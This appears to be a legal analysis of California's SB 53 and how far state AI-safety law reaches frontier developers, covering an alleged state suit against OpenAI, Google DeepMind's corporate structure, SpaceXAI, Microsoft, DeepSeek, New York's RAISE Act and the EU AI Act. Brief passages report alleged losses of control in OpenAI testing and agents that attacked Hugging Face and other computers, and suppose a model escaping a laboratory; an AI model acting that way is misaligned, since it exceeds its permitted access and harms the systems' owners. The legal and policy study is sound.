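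In the introduction to its complaint, California refers only to OpenAI's "research environment", testing environment and internal infrastructure, without naming a data center or saying which state the computers were in. OpenAI's best-known site is in Abilene, Texas, but the test could have run elsewhere, because testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. The omission suggests that Bonta does not think his claims depend on the location. If OpenAI wants to rely on the location, it may have to disclose details about its computers that it has kept private.

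### Whether a court order could cover computers elsewhere

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance. Such an order would bind the company and the people who run it, wherever its computers are.

OpenAI's own actions show that it could stop work at its data centers without asking any host state to intervene. Headwaters Wire reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October.

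OpenAI could still argue that California law does not give the court a reason to control testing in Texas, or that the dormant Commerce Clause forbids it. The strength of either argument would depend on the order's wording. The table gives examples of what a judge might require.

| Possible order | Who would carry it out | Strength of an objection based on location |
|---|---|---|
| Stop misleading the public about safeguards | Managers and communications staff, mainly in San Francisco | Weak |
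| Report every loss of control to the Attorney General | Safety and legal staff at headquarters | Weak |
| Run no high-risk test unless someone is monitoring it | Engineers, wherever they work | Fairly weak if they work in California |
| Isolate test computers from the internet | Engineers, often by remote control, and sometimes staff at the data center | Stronger if the computers are in another state |
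| Let inspectors into a rented data center | The owner of the data center | Strongest, and the owner is not a defendant |

OpenAI would probably cite *Sharpsmart* against the orders about test computers. In that case, a federal appeals court thought California could not dictate how a company treated medical waste in Kentucky. Bonta could answer that waste treated in Kentucky stays there, while an agent running in Texas can attack a computer in Fresno within seconds, so a rule about test security would protect Californians from a direct threat. But no court seems to have decided how much this difference matters for AI agents, and the agents in this case mostly attacked targets outside California.

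*Sharpsmart* is also less of an obstacle in San Francisco Superior Court, because state judges do not have to follow it. OpenAI would find it hard to move the lawsuit to federal court, because the state's claims are based on California law and a constitutional defense is not usually enough to transfer a case.

OpenAI's own requests to California would make the objection awkward. In August 2026, it asked the state to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring and stronger cybersecurity throughout development, according to Fortune (2026). Those rules would apply to much the same activity as Bonta's order, and OpenAI does not seem to have asked for an exception for computers in other states. It could still object in court, because supporting a law that also binds all its competitors does not commit it to accepting an order that binds only OpenAI.

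### How much the state could collect

Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant. This is 1/400 of SB 53's maximum penalty, but the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The figures below use numbers from the complaint and assume the court holds both defendants liable for every violation.

| What the court counts | Alleged number | Penalty for both defendants |
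|---|---|---|
| Losses of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Actions the agents took in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |

If the court instead counted every person OpenAI had misled, the total for a million people would be $5 billion. A judge would be unlikely to count violations this way without strong evidence about who saw the statements. But the possibility gives OpenAI a reason to contest the claim about its public assurances, even though the penalty for a single violation is small.

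The state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and to give up profits from the alleged violations. Those profits may be hard to calculate because OpenAI earns nothing from an experimental model while testing it. The state would have to show how much OpenAI saved by skipping safeguards, or how much more it earned because customers trusted its assurances.

### What the case could decide

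No later filing in the case appears to be public as of early December 2026. OpenAI may first respond with a demurrer, a request to dismiss claims that would fail even if all the alleged facts were true. A demurrer could lead to an early ruling on whether the two laws cover the testing of unreleased models. A ruling on location would probably take longer, because the judge would need evidence about where the engineers and computers were.

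Developers would have to wait for an appeal for a firm answer. Even a complete victory for the state would not settle SB 53's definitions, including what it means to "initiate" training. It would also do little to clarify whether California law reaches a laboratory in London, because both defendants are run from San Francisco.

The nonprofits' lawsuit also relies on the Unfair Competition Law, and it may be a better test for companies based elsewhere because the defendants include two companies from the SpaceX group, which is based in Texas. But private plaintiffs, unlike the Attorney General, must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The court could dismiss their case on that ground without considering where SpaceX's conduct took place.

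Bonta has already used the same law, the Unfair Competition Law, against an organization based outside California. The lead defendant in *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al* is a Florida corporation with its main office in Orlando. The state evidently thinks the law can reach a company headquartered elsewhere, although filing a lawsuit does not show that a court agrees.

OpenAI and the state could also settle. The company could accept testing rules for all its computers, including those in Texas, and avoid a ruling on whether California had the power to impose them. Other developers would then know what Bonta wanted from OpenAI but could still argue that the law did not require the same of them.

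## Apply the test to four developers

Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek all offer AI models to people in California, but only Google DeepMind has a parent company with its headquarters there. SpaceXAI belongs to a Texas company, while Microsoft runs its business from Washington State and DeepSeek from Hangzhou, China. How far SB 53 applies to each developer depends on which company trained a frontier model and what that company did in California.

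### The companies behind Google DeepMind

Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by combining DeepMind, a London laboratory, with Google Brain, a research team based mainly in California. The name refers to a part of the Alphabet group with staff in several countries, so it does not show which company trained a model.

The London company is DeepMind Technologies Limited. Its only share belongs to another British company, DeepMind Holdings, whose parent companies include Google LLC, the American company that runs Google, and Alphabet. According to DeepMind Technologies' *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, bringing the two teams together had "no impact on the operations of the company". The company had two directors that year, and Demis Hassabis, who then led the laboratory, was not one of them.

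| Item in the 2024 accounts | Figure | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £1,325 million, all from other Alphabet companies | The group pays for the research |
| Staff and related costs | £1,012 million, billed by other Alphabet companies | Other companies employ the researchers |
| Computer equipment | Cost £709,000 when new, now valued at zero | The company does not own the chips that train Gemini |
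| Electricity and heating | 7.4 million kilowatt-hours | The company runs offices, not large data centers |
| Money owed by other Alphabet companies | £459 million | The company has assets within the group |

DeepMind Technologies' directors report that other Alphabet companies directly employ its whole workforce, including its researchers. *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, a DeepMind Technologies document on Alphabet's website, says the same. Neither source names the employers, so an engineer in London could work for a British Google company or an American one. An investigator would need the employment contract to find out which.

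The accounts also make it very unlikely that the London company runs the computers. Google's data center in Omaha would use 7.4 million kilowatt-hours in about 31 hours at the power Epoch AI estimates for it.

The company might still pay for computing that another Alphabet company provides. Excluding staff and related costs, its administrative expenses were about £102 million in 2024, enough to buy roughly three days of the computing that Anthropic rents from SpaceX. But in 2023 they were £564 million. The directors attribute the fall in expenses to lower charges from the group and do not say what the charges were for. The London company probably did not pay for much of Gemini's training in 2024, but it may have paid for some in 2023.

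It is harder to tell who owns the finished models. DeepMind Technologies sells research as a service, adds a profit margin to its fees, and transfers control of the service to its customers as it does the work. Under contracts like these, the customer often owns the results, so the models may well belong to Google. The company's balance sheet lists no models among its assets, but companies normally record their own research as an expense, so the models could be missing from it even if the company owned them.

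### Who trained Gemini

Google fits the definition of a frontier developer much better than its London subsidiary does. Google owns the data centers, pays for the research through the group and sells Gemini to the public. California's case would be even stronger if Google's managers in Mountain View decide when to start a training run, because initiating the training may be enough to make a company a developer.

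A reorganization in August 2026 helps the state on that point. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*, Kavukcuoglu had moved to California within the previous year, and oversight of Gemini moved there too. By late November, Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) was calling Kavukcuoglu the laboratory's chief.

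Google disputes that power is moving to California. Its spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and its autonomy over research. Hassabis is now DeepMind's chairman and has a new post as Alphabet's chief scientist, according to a wire report published by Euronext.

The spokesperson was responding to a story about unhappy employees, but Google's lawyers could make the same point in court to argue that people in London make the important decisions. That could make the London company a frontier developer without necessarily freeing Google from its own duties. The state would also have to look at each model separately, because a manager who moved to California in 2026 probably did not start a 2024 training run from Mountain View.

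Release decisions are easier to connect to Google. Google (2026) says in an update on its AI practices that new models need approval from Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum. Senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board also sit on a council that considers the future of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work). Google describes the council as an addition to the Launch Review forum.

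Alphabet is a weaker target than Google. Its directors serve on the council, and DeepMind Technologies gives Alphabet's board information about research collaborations and compliance. Under *Bestfoods*, that looks like ordinary supervision, which would not make Alphabet a frontier developer. The information could still be useful evidence, and Alphabet would struggle to keep it from a California court because its headquarters are in Mountain View.

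### Google's safety framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) supports treating Google as the developer. The current version, 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, describes the policies of "Google". Earlier versions used the name "Google DeepMind", according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research group GovAI. Neither name identifies a legal entity, but the change makes it harder for Google to present the framework as the policy of its London lab.

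Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate framework to meet SB 53 and European rules. Google does not appear to have done so, according to the GovAI post. Google's framework links to Anthropic's SB 53 document in a footnote about related work, and the overview ties Google's approach to its AI Principles. Google can therefore follow SB 53 in practice without conceding which of its companies is legally required to comply.

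The framework's existence also does not show that Google accepts the law. Google published the first version in May 2024, well before SB 53. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third on 22 September 2025, a week before Newsom signed the Act. SB 53 had been in force for more than three months when Google updated the framework in April 2026 and may have influenced that update, but developers also had European rules to consider.

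SB 53 also applies to the contents of the framework, which must cover risks from internal use. Google could face a dispute over this requirement. Its framework sets capability thresholds for different dangers. If a model reaches a threshold for misuse, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, Google requires an assessment of its deployment safeguards only before releasing it outside the company. For models that could speed up AI research or escape human control, Google also requires the assessment before "high-risk internal deployment". The state might ask how Google decides that an internal use is high-risk, and why researchers can use a model with dangerous biological skills without the same assessment.

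Google's security promises would be difficult to enforce at a distant data center. The new standard for models that pass a misuse threshold includes teams that look for insider threats, background checks for people with sensitive access, and 24-hour incident response. But Google can keep developing a model without reaching the recommended level if it "otherwise" considers its security adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies do. To prove a breach in Nebraska, California would have to show that Google had neither met the standard nor properly decided to depart from it. Records of that decision may well be in Mountain View, so the state would at least have an act in California to examine.

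The framework is vague about who makes such decisions. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a deployment independently of the executives. The GovAI author likewise criticized the framework for not explaining who can block a release. California therefore can't tell from the framework alone whether an unsafe decision was made in Mountain View or London.

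Google also publishes model cards for Gemini, which could serve as its transparency reports if they contain the required information and appear by the release date.

### What depends on the London company

For a Gemini model that Google has released, California hardly needs to reach the London company, because Google itself is at home in the state. The Governor counted Google among California's companies when announcing SB 53. The state can hold Google to all of SB 53's publishing and reporting duties. As with any San Francisco developer, it is uncertain whether SB 53 covers a breach of the framework that happens only at a data center outside the state.

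The London company matters more if its researchers train a model that never leaves the laboratory. Suppose an engineer in London uses Google's computers in Nebraska to train a research model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and nobody in Mountain View asked for it. DeepMind Technologies could say that it cannot have trained anything because it has no employees and no computers. The engineer's employer could say that it only lends staff to the laboratory. Google could say that it bought research and supplied a data center, but did not train a model.

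A judge would probably be reluctant to conclude that a frontier model had trained itself. California could quote the London company's statement that it "specialises in AI systems development", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that it develops nothing. The state could also argue that Google used its own computing power to have the model trained. Job logs might settle the matter if they showed that someone in California had approved the run. If the London company acted alone, however, the presumption against extraterritorial reach would be a serious obstacle.

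The London company would clearly exceed SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Its revenue of £1,325 million was worth about $1.7 billion, more than three times the threshold, even without its parents' revenue. Payments from other companies in a laboratory's group count as gross revenue, even if they make up most of the total, because the Act contains no exception for them.

DeepMind Technologies doesn't sell Gemini, so it might not have to publish its own transparency report. If Google is also a developer and publishes a full report, the state would have little reason to pursue the question.

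Internal use can also happen abroad, as when a researcher in London uses an unreleased Gemini model that Google trained in the United States. In the summary at the front of the California Legislature's bill, *Artificial intelligence models*, the duty concerns risk from a large developer's "internal use of its frontier models". That wording specifies whose model is used but not where the user works. Google should therefore include the London researchers' use in its own summaries, unless it can show that use by a separate company is not internal.

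That argument would gain Google little for ordinary office work, because giving the model to a separate company would then count as deployment and require a public report. But giving someone a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it is not deployment, and developing and evaluating models is the laboratory's main job. If a court treated the London company as a third party, the company's most important work could fall outside both duties, which is a good reason to treat that work as internal.

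Researchers in London would find it hard to use SB 53's whistleblower protection, because the company that employs them may not be a frontier developer. If Google itself employs them, that problem goes away, but they would still have to persuade a court that California's Legislature meant the law to cover jobs in London.

Suing DeepMind Technologies in California would be harder than suing Google, but perhaps not impossible. DeepMind's accounts list no branches outside the United Kingdom, and being owned by a California group does not make it at home in the state. Its research contracts may give it specific ties to California, particularly if one of its customers is Google in Mountain View. If so, those contracts would help a plaintiff most in a case about work DeepMind did for Google.

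The Attorney General could try to treat the two companies as one. DeepMind Technologies has no staff of its own and pools cash with other Alphabet companies, both signs that courts look for in alter ego cases. But it has audited accounts and charges a margin for its work. It also made a profit of £174 million in 2024, so it could easily pay a $1 million penalty and doesn't look like a device for avoiding creditors.

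Collecting the penalty might be easier than establishing jurisdiction. Other Alphabet companies owed the London company £459 million (about $575 million) at the end of 2024. If Google in California owed part of that amount, a court could order it to pay $1 million to the state. Google LLC has also promised the London directors in writing to give the company enough support to pay its creditors for at least a year. California was not a party to that promise and may not be able to enforce it, but the promise makes an unpaid penalty less likely.

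### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI began as xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. xAI bought the social network X in March 2025 and became part of SpaceX in early 2026. SpaceX has its main office in Starbase, Texas.

SpaceXAI is almost certainly a frontier developer. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* identified three models that met SB 53's thresholds at the time of writing, from developers including xAI. The explainer is less reliable about the law itself, since it gives the maximum fine as $10 million, a figure that predates the final amendments. But the size of SpaceXAI's data centers also suggests that it is a frontier developer.

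The merger makes it unclear whether SpaceX's 2025 revenue counts toward xAI's total under SB 53. The $500 million test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, and xAI did not belong to SpaceX in 2025. The test includes affiliates' revenue, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but the Act does not specify the date on which two companies must be affiliates. This probably makes no difference, because xAI already owned X in 2025, and X's advertising and subscriptions almost certainly brought in more than $500 million. From January 2027, SpaceX's revenue for 2026 will count, and a single month of Anthropic's payments for computing exceeds the threshold.

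SpaceXAI's remaining ties to California are harder to determine. SpaceX still has a large site in Hawthorne, near Los Angeles, and xAI had its main office in Palo Alto before the merger. If the engineers who train Grok still work in Palo Alto, California's position is much stronger than it would seem from SpaceX's Texas address, because they would be starting the training runs and overseeing the models in the state. Rocket engineers in Hawthorne would not strengthen California's position, however many there are.

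California's jurisdiction also depends on whether SpaceXAI is still a separate company. A subsidiary has its own principal place of business, so if SpaceXAI is separate and its managers run it from Palo Alto, it would be at home in California even though its parent is not. If SpaceX has absorbed the business and directs it from Starbase, California would need specific jurisdiction. It should have that for claims about the Grok models SpaceX offers to Californians, but may well lack it for claims about internal use elsewhere.

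SpaceXAI has a published framework. Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded xAI's Risk Management Framework, dated 20 August 2025, about a month before SB 53 became law. The institute's 2026 index lists xAI among the companies that have since published fuller versions, but gives it a failing grade. The index's reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of the company's risk thresholds to its deployment decisions.

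SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A framework that leaves out how risk affects deployment could fail that requirement as soon as the company publishes it, and the Attorney General would not need evidence from Memphis to prove the violation. But if a court found that the framework met the minimum, the Attorney General would have few specific promises to enforce. xAI has also issued model cards for some Grok models, which could serve as transparency reports.

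xAI has been reluctant to accept California's authority over AI, and it sued over AB 2013, the state's law on training data. But a company normally cannot challenge a law that does not affect it, so xAI presumably expected AB 2013 to apply. It does not appear to have brought a similar case against SB 53, and Bullock treats the company's framework as an effort to comply.

That compliance shows California can influence a company based in Texas, but it would not stop SpaceX from arguing in court that SB 53 does not cover a particular model or data center. Companies often follow a law even when they doubt it applies to them, because a lawsuit would cost more than writing a document.

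### Microsoft

Microsoft has its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, so California courts do not have general jurisdiction over it. But it has a campus in Mountain View, and its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub run their businesses from the San Francisco Bay Area. It also sells software and computing to many Californians.

Microsoft's cloud computing business, Azure, took in more than $100 billion in a year, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Azure Revenue Surpasses $100 Billion for the First Time* (2026). That is more than 200 times SB 53's revenue threshold.

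But revenue matters only if Microsoft is a frontier developer, which is much less certain than it is for Google or SpaceXAI. A Brookings article lists Microsoft among the companies that SB 53 covers, but it also wrongly states that no model had yet passed 10^26 operations, so it is poor evidence that a Microsoft model has done so. Microsoft trains its own models under the name MAI. It also sells access to OpenAI's models, but selling another company's models does not make it a developer.

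Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI does not make it a frontier developer under SB 53. It could become one by fine-tuning an OpenAI model, but probably only if a court counted the computing operations OpenAI used to train that model toward Microsoft's total. SB 53's definition leaves that question open, and the answer could affect many Microsoft products.

Microsoft published a frontier safety policy before SB 53 took effect. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists Microsoft among twelve companies with such policies. Many of these policies grew out of promises that companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The list includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, which probably did not write their policies with California in mind. Publishing a policy is therefore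 weak evidence that Microsoft accepts SB 53, and it does not establish that the policy meets the Act's requirements.

If Microsoft trains a frontier model and offers it to Californians, the state has a strong case for requiring a transparency report. Californians would also be among the users of any model that caused an incident, which would strengthen the case for requiring incident reports. A California court should have power over a claim about sales to Californians, and the state could collect a penalty from Microsoft's plentiful property there and from the money that customers there owe it.

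The other duties depend on where Microsoft's people work. If managers in Redmond write the framework and decide how the company uses its own models, most of the relevant conduct happens in Washington State. If researchers in Mountain View started a particular model's training or used it before release, California would have a link to the work on that model. LinkedIn's offices would not provide that link unless LinkedIn staff had taken part in the work.

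The difference between practical influence and legal duty probably matters most for Microsoft. It can afford to meet California's requirements everywhere, and many of its business customers would expect it to. If Microsoft refused, the Attorney General would first have to prove that the company had trained a frontier model.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so anyone in California can download and run them. It also offers a chatbot that runs on computers DeepSeek chooses. The company has no known office in the state.

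The Assembly committee named a DeepSeek model as an example of a frontier model, but DeepSeek's best-documented large model falls well below SB 53's threshold. The amount of computing used to train a language model is roughly:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training sets, and tokens are the short pieces of text from which a model learns. For each token, DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

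6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about 3 percent of SB 53's threshold. The better-known R1 model is V3 with further training, and it would be a frontier model only if that training had used nearly 30 times as much computing as the original run. The calculation doesn't cover DeepSeek's newer models, but even a model with twice V3's active parameters and training text would reach only about 13 percent of the threshold. Efficient training can therefore keep a capable model outside the Act.

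DeepSeek has no published safety framework and received a failing grade, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. It also did not return the institute's survey, so there is less information about its internal practices than about Google's. The French developer Mistral scored even lower, and the institute advised both companies to publish a framework. These grades measure safety practices and do not show that either company has broken SB 53, which does not require a developer to publish anything if all its models stay below 10^26 operations.

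DeepSeek does not appear to have taken a public position on whether SB 53 applies to it. It has little reason to for now, but a large enough training run could make it a frontier developer, and perhaps a large frontier developer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's revenue would count along with DeepSeek's. If their combined revenue were below $500 million, DeepSeek would face no penalty under the Act.

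California's power over DeepSeek would depend partly on how the company offers its model. After *Briskin*, a federal court in California could well find that DeepSeek had aimed its own chatbot at the state, but downloads of the model from another company's website would be a weaker connection to California.

A California company that runs the downloaded model does not take over DeepSeek's duties. It could become a frontier developer by training the model further, but with V3 it would have to add nearly 10^26 operations. SB 53 places no separate duty on websites that host models or companies that offer them to customers, so the state could not use such a company to obtain the report that DeepSeek had failed to publish.

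Even if the Attorney General won a judgment against DeepSeek, collecting it could be close to impossible, because a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce a California penalty. The state could try to take money that California customers owed DeepSeek, but people who download its models for free owe it nothing. SB 53 does not authorize a ban on using DeepSeek's models, and a separate law that did would have constitutional problems of its own.

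### How the answers compare

In the table, "clear" means the known facts leave the company little to argue, "arguable" means a court could rule for either side, and "doubtful" means California would probably lose. Every row after the first assumes the company has trained a frontier model. The DeepMind Technologies column covers only the London company, and the SpaceXAI column assumes its managers work in Texas.

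| Question | Google | DeepMind Technologies | SpaceXAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has it trained a frontier model or initiated the training? | Clear | Arguable | Clear | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Does it meet the revenue test? | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | Arguable |
| Does it owe a transparency report on a model that Californians use? | Clear | Arguable | Clear | Clear | Arguable |
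| Must it publish a framework? | Clear | Doubtful | Arguable | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Must it send summaries of risk from internal use? | Clear | Doubtful | Arguable | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Must it follow its framework at a data center outside California? | Arguable | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Can a California court hear a claim about a model that Californians use? | Clear | Arguable | Clear | Clear | Arguable |
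| Can a California court hear a claim about internal use elsewhere? | Clear | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Could the state collect a penalty? | Clear | Arguable | Clear | Clear | Doubtful |

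## Draft a rule that is harder to avoid

California's claims against the four developers are weakest for models that a company uses only internally and for data centers outside the state. Part of that weakness comes from the Constitution, but much of the rest exists because SB 53 doesn't address location. The Legislature could fix that, but it would have to choose which connection to California triggers a developer's duties, and some developers could avoid any connection it chose.

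| The duty depends on | Gap it closes | Gap it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Where the processors are | Local officials can inspect the site | The developer trains its next model in another state |
| Where the company has its headquarters | A San Francisco company that trains in Texas | The headquarters move, or the laboratory is a separate company abroad |
| Where the customers are | A Texas or London company that sells to Californians | Models that the developer never releases |
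| Whether anyone develops, deploys or operates the model in the state | Unreleased models with staff in the state | Disputes over how small a part of the work is enough |
| Who controls the developer | Laboratories in separate subsidiaries | Parents that take no part in the research owe duties |
| Who runs the computers | Developers that hide behind other companies | Most of the large sites are in other states |
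| Where the harm happens | Any developer in the world | The duty begins only after someone suffers harm |

### New York's scope clause

New York combined several of these links in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators rewrote it in 2026 to follow SB 53, and many of its definitions match California's word for word. But the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, covers a model only if it is "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state.

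Suppose a company trains a frontier model in Texas, uses it only inside the company and has no staff in New York. The model does not count as deployed, because no third party can use it, and nobody has developed or operated it in New York. The RAISE Act therefore does not cover the model, even if the company sells an older one to millions of New Yorkers. Under SB 53, a California court would have to work out the same answer from a presumption about what legislators intended.

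The answer is less certain if the company has a small research team in Manhattan, because the RAISE Act defines "deploy" but not "develop" or "operate". If the team wrote some of the training code, the company probably developed the model partly in New York. If the team only sends requests to the finished model, the state would have to argue that a model running on Texas servers operates wherever people use it. An AI agent that logs in to a computer in Manhattan raises a similar question. On the broadest reading, a model that escaped from a London laboratory would start "operating" in New York when it broke into a server there, and the laboratory would owe duties it could not have planned for.

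The clause also leaves a gap for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. A company could keep the large model in Texas and release only the small one in New York. The clause would not cover the large model, and the small one could fall below the computing threshold. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

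The same words would have a greater effect in a California statute, because so many of the engineers work there. A San Francisco company that designs a model and starts its training from headquarters develops it partly in California, even if the processors are elsewhere. The clause would therefore cover the internal model in Texas that is so hard to cover under SB 53. It would not cover a research model that DeepMind's London staff trained without help from California.

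MultiState suggests that the clause could also help New York against a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause. That seems right where a substantial part of the work is done in the state. But "in part" could also cover a single engineer working from home there, and a court might not let the state regulate a whole model on that basis.

Illinois passed its own frontier AI law in 2026, with transparency duties much like California's. The Illinois law may still cover different models, since New York copied most of California's duties but added its own limit on territory. Anyone applying the Illinois law should check its scope clause separately.

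### What New York will learn about ownership

A large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, even in part. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out what the statement must contain:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
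- its owners;
- three people whom officials can contact.

If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of the developer or did in the past five years. If the ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50 percent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. A company that fails to file or to correct false information can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

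This could help California too. Google's safety framework does not identify the legal entity that owes the duties, but New York's registration form requires a name. If Google LLC registers as the large frontier developer, it would struggle to argue in a California court that only its London subsidiary meets California's nearly identical definition. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration is already open and that developers must register by 1 January.

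The form covers the developer's owners but not its sister companies, so it would not reveal that one company employs the researchers while another releases the model. It also leaves out who owns the data centers. New York must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the Act does not expressly require it to publish their owners' names. California could get the missing facts by requiring each developer to name the companies that employ its research staff, supply its computers, hold its model weights and sell its models.

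### Rules for corporate groups

The vetoed SB 1047 had a provision for groups that use their structure to avoid liability. The provision was still in the final version. It told courts to disregard corporate formalities and make affiliated companies jointly liable, to the maximum extent the law allowed, if two conditions were met:

1. The companies had designed their structure to limit or avoid liability, purposely and unreasonably.
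2. As a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or a court order.

Joint liability would let the state collect the whole penalty from whichever affiliate had the money. The provision would help if a parent moved its laboratory into an empty company just before a lawsuit. It would do little about Google DeepMind, which was a separate British company long before California had a frontier AI law and can easily pay a $1 million penalty. The provision also covered only liability for violations, so it did not require a parent to publish a framework when its subsidiary was the developer. Nor could it give a California court power over a laboratory with no ties to the state.

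A legislature could instead place a duty on the parent. For example, it could require a California company that controls a frontier developer to make sure the developer publishes a framework and sends its reports. The parent would be at home in California, and if it did nothing, its failure would take place there. This would close most of the gap for a London laboratory with a California parent, and the state would not have to sue the laboratory. But the Legislature would have to define "control", and some parents would have to supervise research they had deliberately left to others. The duty would not affect a laboratory with no California parent.

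The smaller gaps need more precise wording. SB 53 could specify that a company initiates training when it directs another company to do it, so a parent company's instructions would count. New York's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". If California added those words to its definition of a frontier developer, two sister companies that planned a training run together could not each claim to be below the threshold.

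### Duties on the owners of computers

SB 1047 would also have regulated companies that operate computing clusters. It defined a cluster as machines connected at more than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. About 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips would have met that threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google's Omaha site has nearly four times that capacity and Colossus 2 about 22 times.

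When a customer used enough capacity to train a model covered by the bill, the operator had to:

- identify the customer, its means of payment and its business purpose;
- assess whether it intended to train such a model;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request;
- be able to shut down the computers the customer was using.

These records would help an investigator who knows who owns a data center but not which company is training a model there. They would also reveal a developer that failed to come forward. SB 53 relies on developers to work out that the law covers them, and a small or foreign company might stay silent.

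SB 1047 had the same problem with location as SB 53. If its cluster rules applied only to machines in California, they would have missed every large site in Epoch AI's data that the biggest developers are known to use. If they also applied to a cluster in Tennessee, California would have been directly regulating a Tennessee business, to which it has a weaker link than it has to the developer.

California could reach some of the same records through the developer's contracts. It could require a developer to rent computers only from owners that agree to keep access logs, report security breaches and admit an auditor. The developer would sign the contract in San Francisco, and the owner could still refuse it. A large owner might well refuse, at least while computers are scarce. But California could defend a penalty against a developer for signing a contract without those terms much more easily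 than an order to a data center in Memphis.

### The European approach

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to a company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even for free.

The Act's definition of a "provider" also covers groups that split training from sales. It includes a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Suppose a laboratory trains a model, and its sister company pays for the work and sells the result. The sister company may have no duties under SB 53 because it did no training, but it would probably be the provider under the European definition.

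Article 54 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorized representative there before it places its model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documents, keeps a copy for ten years and gives regulators information when they ask. Regulators can contact the representative instead of the provider. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell regulators why. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of that number.

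A representative would mainly help California get evidence. If a London company had to keep its test results and incident records with someone in Sacramento, the Attorney General would not need to ask an English judge for them. California could also require the company, as a condition of selling models in the state, to agree that state courts may hear SB 53 claims against it. That consent would cover far fewer claims than Pennsylvania's registration law does, so it should be easier to defend. Neither requirement would guarantee payment unless the company also had to post a bond, because the representative may have almost no assets.

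Neither device would help much with a model that never leaves the company. A recital to the AI Act excludes models used only for internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Recitals explain the law's purpose but are not rules. A laboratory could therefore use a dangerous model for research in Texas without placing it on the European market.

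### What California is considering

Newsom returned to some of SB 1047's ideas two years after his veto. In Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September 2026, the Governor of California asked for recommendations on four changes to state law:

- independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file;
- auditors embedded "onsite in their labs" at all large frontier developers;
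- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which outside experts would test on an ongoing basis;
- reporting of a range of loss-of-control incidents.

In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the vetoed bill. The order also returns to the idea of independent audits, which legislators had removed from SB 53. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

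Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November, two days after they were due, and they go further than the order. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes baseline standards set by the state, independent testing at every stage of training and deployment, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

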